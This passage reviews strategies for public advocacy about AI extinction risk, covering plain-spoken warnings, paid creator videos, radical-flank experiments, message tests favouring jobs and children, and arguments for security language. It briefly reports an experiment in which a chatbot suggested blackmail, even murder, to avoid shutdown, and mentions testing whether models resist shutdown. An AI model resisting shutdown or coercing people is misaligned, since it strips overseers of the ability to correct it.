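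If that was his view, plain speaking means that advocates accept a worse chance of winning today's vote to have a better argument later. People who expect superintelligence within a few years expect few more votes before it arrives. But they also think a weak law wouldn't save anyone, so they lose little if one doesn't pass.

The same critic suggested that advances in AI alone could explain the interest Soares had met in Washington, because they had made officials more receptive. Soares's friend also noted that courage working in 2025 does not mean it would have worked in 2023. If they are right, advocates who spoke cautiously in 2023 may have judged their audience correctly, but caution may now be outdated advice.

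The word "plainly" also proved ambiguous in the discussion. Soares tells people to say what they believe, and he believes that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but many people in the movement put the risk much lower. One commenter said that people could simply state, without shame, that the threat is real and society should do more about it. Another, who put the risk at about 25%, could not honestly tell people just to "stop", because some ways of stopping might make things worse. He compared such a demand to that of Iranian leftists who confidently called for an end to the Shah's regime but did not control what replaced it.

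Soares wants people with different estimates to begin with what they agree on, that companies are recklessly racing to build something they barely understand. This is reasonable advice, but it makes his principle less distinctive. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% but announces that everyone will die is no more sincere than the guests at his dinner.

Soares makes a stronger case when he objects to the argument that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention. As one commenter pointed out, people are often told to act on a remote possibility because the stakes are huge, and many have learned to distrust this argument because promoters of conspiracy theories and get-rich-quick schemes also use it. Soares wants advocates who think the danger is large to say "I'm not talking about a tiny risk", which at least gives listeners a claim about the world to dispute.

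### Paying for an audience

Miotti thinks the public and most officials haven't heard that superintelligence could cause extinction. He argues that countries will make the sacrifices needed to prevent it only if they understand the danger deeply, so a campaign has to raise awareness before it can win laws and treaties. ControlAI briefs lawmakers and also tries to reach their constituents, largely through people who already have an online audience.

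Between December 2024 and January 2026, ControlAI published 14 videos with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers in total. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* shows why the group pays for such collaborations. All the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views combined, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the popular science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million.

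Other organisations have copied the approach or arrived at it independently. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media programme and plans to spend $100,000 a month on it. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required experienced creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, and they could cover job losses as well as catastrophe. At its closing event, the AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish described practising talking about AI risk with strangers in bars and airports. He had learned to drop terms such as "recursive self-improvement", which meant nothing to them, and to say "I think we might all die", after which they usually wanted to hear more.

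Ladish's method changes both the vocabulary and the message, so it is unclear whether strangers respond to the prospect of extinction or are just relieved to hear an AI researcher use ordinary English. An advocate who warned about job losses in the same friendly, direct way might be as effective.

Views are a poor measure of either effect. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The new title made more people click, but that doesn't mean more of them believed the argument or acted on it.

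The view count of a sponsored video also reflects the creator's popularity. Hank Green, the host of SciShow, says he takes a range of opinions on AI seriously but personally leans towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Some of his viewers presumably watched because they like SciShow and finished the video agreeing with him.

Measuring recruitment requires a count of what viewers did next, and ControlAI has one. More than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States used its online tools to contact their lawmakers, a substantial result for a group with fewer than 15 staff. But the two sponsored videos alone had 3.4 million views, so even if those videos had prompted all of these people, fewer than one view in a hundred would have led someone to contact a lawmaker. The rate for a typical video is probably lower, since there were a dozen other videos and some people must have found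 the tools in other ways.

ControlAI also reports more than 160,000 messages to lawmakers, about five for each person who wrote. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that emails from the group's British subscribers won the support of perhaps five to ten of the more than 110 parliamentarians who have backed the campaign. Those subscribers, about a quarter of a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, sent over 10,000 of the messages. Most of the other parliamentarians came through direct briefings.

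None of these figures comes from a comparison between a blunt message and a milder one, so the 30,000 might be due more to a convenient online form than to plain speaking. ControlAI could test this by sending half of its new subscribers an appeal about extinction and the other half an appeal about something like national security, then counting how many in each half write to a lawmaker.

PauseAI asks more of its supporters. A volunteer in the LessWrong discussion admitted to being "very bad at grassroots organizing and lobbying" but had still started a local chapter and had some influence on the office of a federal representative. The volunteer was replying to a reader who said that ordinary people will see a meme about AI risk and lose heart because they see no way to affect the outcome. Giving people something definite to do may limit the kind of discouragement that severe warnings caused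 among nuclear disarmament activists, but one volunteer's story isn't enough to show how often it does.

### Do extreme voices discredit moderate ones?

Some people who share the concern about extinction fear that stating it plainly will hurt advocates with more modest aims. If the public associates AI safety with predictions that everyone will die, it may also dismiss people who want companies to report accidents. Sociologists study this as the effect of a radical flank, the part of a movement with the most extreme demands or tactics. The effect can be negative, when the flank makes the whole movement look unreasonable, or positive, when moderates look more reasonable by comparison. The idea goes back to Herbert Haines, whose 1984 study of how American civil rights groups raised money between 1957 and 1970 found support for a positive effect.

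Extreme tactics clearly tend to hurt the people who use them. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments, with 3,399 participants according to Psyciencia, a psychology website. Participants read about protests for causes that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. The protests varied in how harmful or disruptive they were. Participants consistently gave less support to movements whose protests were extreme, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. They judged such protests immoral, felt less connected to the activists and so identified less with the movement.

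Sympathisers reacted this way too. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Activist's Dilemma* recounts that conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals became less supportive of protesters who stopped carloads of Trump supporters from reaching a rally. The dilemma is that such protests also attract attention and put pressure on institutions. Activists seem not to notice the loss of support. In a pilot study of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they generally expected these tactics to increase popular support. Advocates who report that their audiences respond well to bluntness might be making a similar mistake.

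Those experiments measured support for the movement that protested. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) examined the effect on its more moderate allies, in two online experiments with 2,772 Americans. Participants first read about one activist group, whose demands and tactics the researchers varied separately, and then about a second, moderate group, whose description stayed the same.

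In the first experiment, with 1,116 participants, both groups campaigned for animals. In the version with radical tactics, members of the first group blocked traffic, poured animal blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocated violence. People who read this version rated their support for the moderate group at an average of 5.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.01 among people who read about peaceful marches and teach-ins. The second experiment, with 1,656 participants, used climate groups. The radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at their employees' cars. These tactics raised support for the moderates from about 69 to 73 on a 100-point scale, and willingness to sign their petition or attend their event from about 49 to 53.

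These gains were small, about a seventh of a standard deviation for support in both experiments. They appeared among Republicans, Democrats and independents. The moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, which made participants identify with it more.

The study's design may partly explain the result, since participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which invites comparison. Simpson and his colleagues acknowledge that if more time had passed, people might instead have let their impression of the radicals colour their view of the moderates.

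A tougher test came from a real campaign in November 2022, when the British group Just Stop Oil blockaded the M25, the motorway around London, for five days. Ozden and Ostarek's *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling* (2023) describes a nationally representative survey of 1,741 people just before the blockade, of whom 1,415 answered again in the two weeks after it began. The survey was meant to test whether the blockade would change support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), by Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, reported that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth and support it more.

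The survey followed the same people, so a change in who answered is unlikely to explain the result. But the whole country heard about the blockade, so there was no unexposed group for comparison, and the annual UN climate summit was happening at the same time. The effect was also slight. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) says that surveys around real events support a positive flank effect only "to a very small extent".

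Other studies have not found even this benefit to moderate groups. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment with 8,001 French citizens, nearly three times the combined sample of Simpson and colleagues. Extreme protests reduced support for the group responsible and for climate policies such as a carbon tax. They also made people less willing to join the movement and did not increase support for a moderate group.

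*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments in Germany. When coverage of the radical group Last Generation increased, news articles soon became more favourable to the moderate group Fridays for Future, as did comments at left-leaning outlets. Comments at right-leaning outlets became less favourable. The positive effects did not last over longer periods.

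Together, these studies give moderates little reason to fear or want a radical flank. The French result is the most worrying for a movement as a whole because it includes a loss of support for policy. But Simpson and colleagues found no such loss, and neither did two studies of Australian students and British adults described in Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), which concluded that extreme protests hurt the activists but not the wider cause.

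### Radical demands are not radical tactics

Most of this research concerns people who block roads or damage property. Soares and Miotti write books and reports, pay for videos and talk to politicians. Their tactics are conventional, and only their demand that nobody build superintelligence is radical. A participant in the LessWrong discussion endorsed bolder warnings on the condition that advocates avoid tactics like obstructing traffic.

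The study by Simpson and colleagues is therefore especially useful here, because it varied demands separately from tactics. In one version, a radical climate group wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. In another, the same group wanted to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years. This difference had no significant effect on support for a separate, moderate climate group. A radical animal group's demand to end all human consumption of animals also had no significant effect on support for a moderate animal group, although it made people identify with the moderate group slightly more. If AI resembles these cases, a campaign to ban superintelligence will neither discredit people who want safety audits nor make them look more sensible.

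Radical demands did reduce support for the group making them. Average support for the animal group fell from 4.46 to 2.53 on the seven-point scale when it demanded an end to using animals for food, a bigger drop than radical tactics caused. This should worry ControlAI and PauseAI more than the supposed harm to their moderate allies. The comparison may be too harsh, though, because giving up meat, or petrol within a year, would disrupt most people's lives, while forgoing superintelligence wouldn't take away anything most people now have.

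Conventional tactics also help advocates who want the public to understand a specific danger. When Berglund and colleagues surveyed 250 people in 2023, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. Newspapers had covered the disruption. An advocate who explains extinction risk for ten minutes in a sponsored video reaches fewer people than a national scandal would, but those people at least hear the argument.

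The Stanford account lists inflammatory rhetoric alongside threats and disruption as behaviour that the public tends to judge immoral. A warning that superintelligence could kill everyone is frightening, but it does not have to accuse anyone. One reader of Soares's essay wanted advocates to go further and morally stigmatise the people who lead, fund and work in the AI industry. Such condemnation would also be plain speaking, but it is much closer to the rhetoric that the experiments suggest will backfire.

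### When both wings have the same name

All of these studies concern causes other than AI, and there seems to be no comparable published experiment on AI safety groups. The biggest obstacle to applying the studies to AI safety is that they gave the radicals and the moderates different names. Participants could compare Climate Action Today with Global Warming Warning because they knew these were two organisations. A voter who knows AI safety groups only as "doomers" cannot make a similar comparison. Political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump use that word for the whole AI safety community, according to the Inquirer.

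Simpson and colleagues anticipated this, writing that if opponents persuade the public that two factions are really one, or close allies, the benefit to moderates could shrink or even turn into harm. British ministers tried to tie the opposition Labour Party to Just Stop Oil in this way. Grant Shapps, then the energy secretary, called Labour the group's "political wing". Labour still won the next election and kept its policy of refusing new oil and gas licences, so the tactic does not always work. But voters had known Labour for a century, whereas few have heard of any AI safety organisation, so an opponent's description may well be the first they encounter.

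The danger is greatest when someone turns to violence. After an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, was among those who blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lehane's accusation applies to everyone labeled a doomer, including people who think the book is wrong.

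Moderates can respond by distancing themselves. Simpson and colleagues expect this to strengthen the contrast in the moderates' favour, and their results suggest that it is better to draw the line at tactics than at demands. In AI, that line would put Soares, ControlAI and PauseAI on the same side as the people who want audits, since they all use peaceful means, and would separate them from the attacker.

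The delay between messages may matter too. Someone might watch a sponsored video about extinction in spring, first hear of a modest reporting bill in autumn, and mix the two up. An experiment could test this by leaving several weeks between the radical message and the moderate one and telling half of the participants that both came from "doomers".

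## The case for leading with harms people already recognise

Some people who share Soares's fear of extinction think that talking about it is a bad way to start a public movement. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) advise advocates to begin with harms that people already recognise, above all lost jobs and damage to children. They think logic and leading experts support the case for existential risk, and they want policies to reduce that risk.

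Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that uses media to create public urgency about AI. Their co-authors come from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. People in these jobs may understand audiences better than most academics, but they also have an interest in showing that public campaigns are worth funding.

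Trippenbach and colleagues argue that advocates must raise AI's salience, meaning how highly the public ranks it among political issues, and that extinction is the wrong subject to do it with. They reason that politicians respond to public opinion mostly on issues that the public ranks highly. On other issues, lobbyists and officials have more say, and in the United States the technology lobby is strong and the Trump administration is sympathetic to it. Most people want stricter rules for AI but rank the subject low, so politicians can safely ignore their views.

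### Three reasons people might not listen

One reason to lead with familiar harms is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality make people anxious, and they respond by dismissing the message or clinging harder to what they already believe. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would then attract attention but not hold it. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that AI safety advocates overlook this because, unlike most people, they were moved to act by warnings of death.

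People also have poor intuitions about exponential growth. In an old story, a ruler agrees to put one grain on the first square of a chessboard and double the number on each square after that, without realising that the last square will need about nine quintillion grains. Scenarios such as *AI 2027* rely on this kind of growth, since AI systems speed up the research that produces better ones. Readers with no feel for exponential growth will probably find the endings absurd.

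Finally, people engage more with information they can relate to themselves, and most know an AI takeover only from films. Trippenbach and colleagues contrast a takeover with the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California whose death, after conversations with a chatbot, became news in August 2025. Any parent can imagine losing a child this way. Google searches for "AI suicide" surged, and searches for "AI regulation", which had stayed near zero even after the 2023 extinction statement, rose with them.

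The paper concedes that it has no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to warnings about AI. Two of the three are also hard to reconcile with the paper's own examples. If reminders of death repel people, the Raine story should have repelled them, because it is about the death of a child. And anyone who underestimates exponential growth should also underestimate how many jobs AI will take, yet jobs were the paper's most successful theme.

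The lack of personal reference points is a better explanation, though people also worry about things that don't affect them personally. When Clearer Thinking, which runs psychological surveys, asked about 16 possible concerns over AI, more than 40% of participants worried more about society than about their own lives, and only 2.4% worried more about themselves.

There is also some evidence that newcomers can tolerate a blunt warning. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 89 people answered the same questions before and after a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. But the attendees had chosen to come, and they heard the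 argument at length in a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session.

### The message test

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their advice in October 2025 on 1,063 Americans, weighting the sample by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The researchers wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

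This method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), produces a lot of data from a modest number of people. In total, the 1,063 respondents answered 15,945 questions and saw 63,780 messages, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,540 times.

Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. The three messages about children also had the most similar scores, which suggests that the theme works regardless of wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk ranked last.

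The abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". In the detailed results, however, it ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

MaxDiff prevents people from giving everything a high mark, which they tend to do when they rate messages one at a time. But its scores are purely relative, so they don't show whether all six themes are persuasive or none is. The same ranking could result if the best message led 12 people in a hundred to write to their representative and the worst led ten, or if the worst led none. An advocate could use either message in the first case, but the choice would matter a great deal in the second.

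Respondents judged which messages were compelling, but the researchers didn't measure whether the messages changed respondents' beliefs or actions. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about jobs may therefore be poor at recruiting supporters, even though they did best in the test.

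The large number of showings can also make the theme scores look more precise than they are. If respondents picked a message as the best in a quarter of its 3,540 appearances, the sampling error on that figure would be around one percentage point. But each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can pull down a theme's average. Much of the low score for mental health came from a single line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme averaged zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Showing the same three messages about extinction to ten times as many people wouldn't reveal how well a fourth would do.

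The ranking doesn't fit the authors' explanation very neatly either. They conclude that tangible harms do better than abstract ones, yet inequality and mental health problems, which already exist, both ranked below weapons of mass destruction, a theme about a catastrophe that AI hasn't caused. The authors attribute this to current worries about global security. If they are right, a catastrophe can hold people's attention when they already know what it would look like, and advocates might do better to describe an AI-assisted pandemic than to stop talking about catastrophe altogether.

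Extinction also came last in a later trial in another country, which makes it less likely that the earlier result was due to three badly written messages. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial that measured the willingness of 3,467 British adults to act after reading about various AI harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that extinction was the least mobilising, scoring 14 out of 100. This trial also measured only what people say they would do.

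### What people worry about, and how much

The advice to focus on jobs and children originally came from a larger survey that Seismic ran in June 2025, with about 2,000 respondents in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, but 60% were concerned about its effect on human relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 52% would worry if their child became friends with an AI, and 69% if the child fell in love with one.

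Trippenbach and colleagues infer that most people see AI as one part of a system that is making their lives less secure, rather than as a separate problem. Women and poorer people were more worried than average, and poorer people also tend to trust institutions less. An advocate who wants to reach them should therefore start with work and family, then bring in AI. A follow-up in Sweden is consistent with this. In *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* ("AI is expected to make almost everything worse", 2026), the think tank Futurion and Seismic report on a March survey of 2,013 Swedes. Those who expected AI to worsen unemployment within five years outnumbered those who expected it to help by about 30 percentage points, among both men and women. Health care was one of the few areas where Swedes expected an improvement.

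These figures are good evidence that people worry about jobs and relationships, but they don't show that people worry less about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues mention that in various polls, including Seismic's, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, which is as high as the figure for relationships. The case against leading with extinction therefore depends on the message tests rather than on levels of concern.

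The Seismic Foundation also looked for people who might act. It asked respondents to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements, used software to sort the respondents into 20 groups with similar answers, and picked out five whose members worried about AI and had a habit of civic action. In *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the foundation's founder, Sander Volten, calls these groups "five places where it's tinder-dry".

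The paper focuses on two of these groups. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, use AI enthusiastically but fear for their white-collar jobs. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work. The "World Guardians", about 31 million, are older, richer and more progressive. They worry about future generations, climate change and AI decisions in war, and don't feel that their own jobs are especially vulnerable. They seem a natural audience for a warning about humanity's future, so it is odd to cite them in support of messages about personal harm. Both groups vote and sign petitions more than most people, so they would probably be easier to mobilise on any subject.

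### Why extinction loses to other priorities

In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement warning about extinction from AI, and 26% disagreed. Its follow-up study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, surveyed a new sample of 1,101 people and classified the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed.

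The most common explanation, given by 36% of these respondents, was that other problems, often climate change, mattered more. Others were that AI would not cause extinction (23.4%) and that it was not a threat yet (21.6%), though one explanation could count in several categories. Only 2.9%, about ten people, dismissed the idea as science fiction, so films may undermine the warning less than Trippenbach and colleagues fear.

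The statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war probably prompted some of these answers. One person wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Someone who thinks this might still support rules for AI. Rethink Priorities cautions that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions, and it didn't weight this sample to match the population.

The study is now more than three years old, and its "not yet" answers are the most out of date. One respondent felt safe because Siri couldn't take dictation properly. By September 2026, after warnings about rogue AI agents, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

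According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk, but that is no longer true of liberals.

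The objection about other priorities has held up much better. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken around the start of June. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of the sample expected extinction but didn't rank AI that highly, which leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. The rate among the other voters was about one in 18, and rounding could easily account for the gap, so expecting extinction had almost no connection with treating AI as a political priority.

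Persuading people that AI is dangerous may not be enough to make it a priority for them. Leading with jobs wouldn't necessarily work better, since many people worry about AI and employment without making AI a priority either. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. Yet shortly before the November midterm elections, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) described a survey in which voters still placed the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

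How concerned people appear to be about AI depends heavily on the survey question. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, which put it ahead of immigration. A person can list AI among several worries about the future and still leave it out of the two issues that matter most to them at this election.

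### Whether the support would carry over

Even if the strategy works and millions of people demand action on jobs and chatbots, an advocate who fears extinction still needs that demand to produce laws that reduce the risk of extinction, and it might not. A government could respond to fears about unemployment with retraining and benefits, and to fears about children with age limits, none of which would make a superintelligent system safer.

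Trippenbach and colleagues take this objection seriously, but reply that some remedies for everyday harms also apply to catastrophic ones: safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability, and transparency rules that protect whistleblowers. Politicians might adopt these measures in response to teenage suicides, and regulators could then build on them. They compare this to how air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into a single cause called "the environment". They describe the analogy as a heuristic and admit that a campaign could stall at parental controls and content warnings, which might pacify the public without giving regulators any new abilities.

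Some of the four remedies would carry over to extinction risk better than others. Whistleblower protection would carry over almost completely, because employees could use it to report any danger. Testing would carry over in part. A law to protect children would require a company to test how its chatbot answers a distressed teenager, but not whether the model would resist being shut down. A regulator that already had inspectors and legal powers could add that test later. Liability would hardly carry over, because no one would be alive to bring a claim after an extinction.

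The type of story matters too. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of software that helps people imagine how AI policy might affect their own lives, cites earlier research in which stories focused on individual cases failed to change attitudes towards systems. For example, a parent who reads about Adam Raine may decide to check their child's phone without thinking about AI audits.

More encouragingly, advocates may not need to persuade people to support these measures. In the *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from AIPI, an advocacy group, voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. If people already support these policies but give them low priority, a campaign about jobs could draw attention to them.

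Leading with harms people already recognise is a better way to win support for audits than for a ban on superintelligence. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose a pace for AI development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. People who joined the movement to protect their jobs could oppose a halt if it threatened to cause a recession. Others might be happy to let machines do all the work if the government shared out the proceeds.

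### Whether it is a bait and switch

A parent who joins a campaign about chatbots and then learns that its organisers mainly want to prevent human extinction may feel tricked. Soares would expect many listeners to suspect this motive from the start. Opponents could also easily counter that the campaign exploits grieving families to promote a fringe belief. As evidence, they could cite the plan Trippenbach and colleagues have published to build from everyday harms towards policies on catastrophe.

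But an advocate can start with one harm without concealing another. They can sincerely believe both that chatbots hurt children and that superintelligence could kill everyone, and nobody has to present their whole worldview in the first sentence. Organisers deceive people when they deny or hide the larger concern from those who would want to know about it before joining. Trippenbach and colleagues tell campaigners to present each everyday harm as evidence that AI needs broader regulation. A campaign can also move from present harms to catastrophe within a single message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends this order after focus groups with American men and women.

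Being open about the larger concern helps only if people find the connection believable, as Gerhards and Rucht argued about broad frames in general. Of the two winning themes, jobs scored higher in the test, but harm to children is much easier to connect to extinction. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide is doing something its developers didn't want and failed to prevent, and a superintelligence that escaped human control would be a far worse failure of the same kind. Most job losses, by contrast, would happen because AI did what its buyers wanted.

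## The case for official and technical language

Soares wants advocates to lead with extinction, and Trippenbach and colleagues want them to lead with jobs and children, but both plans depend on a public that demands action. In his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Anton Leicht argued that a popular movement would probably do the cause more harm than good. People who agree with him can work through officials, experts and small specialised groups instead. They can also describe the danger in terms officials already use, such as security, testing and standards.

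Official and technical language is attractive because a minister can order a security test without believing that AI might kill everyone, and because opponents have no movement to discredit. However, few people defend the whole approach. Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI policy, makes a detailed case against a movement but doubts that new vocabulary will achieve much by itself.

### Advocacy without a movement

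Leicht thinks that a mass movement needs a simple demand that lasts for years, and that AI safety doesn't have one. If campaigners had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around rules for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, their demand would already be unworkable. Road safety campaigners can switch from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether fewer people die. But nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, so AI safety leaders who changed their demands would struggle to convince members that they were still moving towards their goal.

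He also expects other causes to take over the movement. Many people who joined would be worried about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and would push the movement towards those issues.

A movement could weaken existing support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and Leicht thinks they did so because the opposition to it looked like genuine public feeling. If AI safety funders had spent the previous year organising the voters who opposed it, the moratorium's supporters could have called the opposition astroturf, a sponsored campaign posing as a grassroots one. Leicht says senior Trump administration officials were already dismissing much of the advice they could trace to major AI safety funders.

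Finally, protesters' mistakes would hurt researchers and policy groups who share their name and often their funders. Simpson and colleagues gave a similar warning about cases where the public cannot tell radicals from moderates.

Leicht prefers narrow organisations that each represent a particular group. He points to Encode as a model, a youth advocacy organisation that has made progress with legislation on child sexual abuse material. Others could speak for workers or artists. The public wouldn't think of them primarily as AI safety organisations, so a scandal elsewhere in the field would hurt them less.

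This approach answers guilt by association better than it answers objections about funding. If the same donors pay for the artists' group, opponents can call that astroturf too, and the charge will be fair if the group hides the connection. Artists also have little reason to use their influence to prevent loss of control. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* took the opposite view to Leicht and argued that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants.

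Quiet expert advice has also become less effective. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (February 2025), Leicht recalled that in 2023, when politicians admitted they knew little about AI, experts could brief leaders such as Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. By 2025 many politicians thought they understood AI. An aide could also find out with one search which side an expert had taken over SB 1047, and technical language doesn't make an expert look neutral to someone who knows that.

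### Distancing from effective altruism

Leaders of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, have tried to distance themselves from effective altruism. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) collects their statements. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology". Amanda Askell, an early employee who helps develop the document that sets out Claude's values, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei, the chief executive and Daniela's brother, has also insisted he isn't a member.

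Despite these statements, a memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026 named both siblings as builders of the effective altruist network. Opponents can point to careers, donations and marriages, none of which depend on how a person identifies. A denial may still persuade customers or recruits who have no strong view, but if they later learn of the connections, they may conclude that the speaker was hiding something. Dario Amodei has himself used the word "doomerism" to criticise a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk, yet Trump's allies now present him as the face of it.

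The funder Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Its published reasons don't mention effective altruism, though the change could be read as another departure from the movement. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) explains that the organisation had begun to work with many donors instead of mainly one couple's foundation, and that outsiders confused it with better-known organisations. "Open" also referred partly to an unusual degree of transparency that the organisation had found hard to maintain as it grew.

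The renamed funder turned its programmes into funds that other donors could join, but it kept its mission and its principles for choosing causes, and it continued to support effective altruist work. Whatever the motive for the name change, an official who checks who paid for a policy paper will find the same funder.

### Borrowing the language of security

Some advocates present superintelligence as a threat to national security. In March 2025, Leicht suggested in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that one reason was that Republicans had very little interest in regulating a commercial technology but might want to make a strategic one safer. He was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI safety advocate Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the defence contractor Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed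 that great powers deter one another from building destabilising superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. If the threats worked, nobody would build it, which is what Soares wants, but the paper makes its case in terms of military strategy.

A reader of Leicht's February essay offered another reason, arguing that only the case for security will get rival states to cooperate. The reader described safety as a moral argument about the harm we might do to others, and security as a strategic argument about the harm we might suffer.

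Opponents of regulation also often accept security as a reason for government action. The Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* recommends deregulation to keep American laboratories ahead, but still assigns government the job of dealing with threats to national security, including those from the most advanced models. Advocates can similarly call for testing without arguing about extinction. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that in June 2026 Dario Amodei asked for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" in four areas, including cybersecurity and biological weapons.

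Events that summer partly supported the case for security language. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of a model. An administration that had rejected the word "safety" was willing to hold back commercial products, though probably more because of the models' abilities than anyone's choice of words. It also acted with few rules and little transparency, as critics of the security frame had feared.

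Leicht doubts that a new name can disguise an old agenda. He imagines Saulus, head of AI safety, returning to Congress as Paulus, head of AI security, with the same warnings about loss of control. Someone will ask what the difference is, and the answer cannot be that "security sounds great to Republicans". He thinks a new name can signal a change of policy only if advocates change the policy first, and he saw very little discussion of which proposals they would give up. He concedes that a new name might eventually gain acceptance, though he thinks advocates don't have that long.

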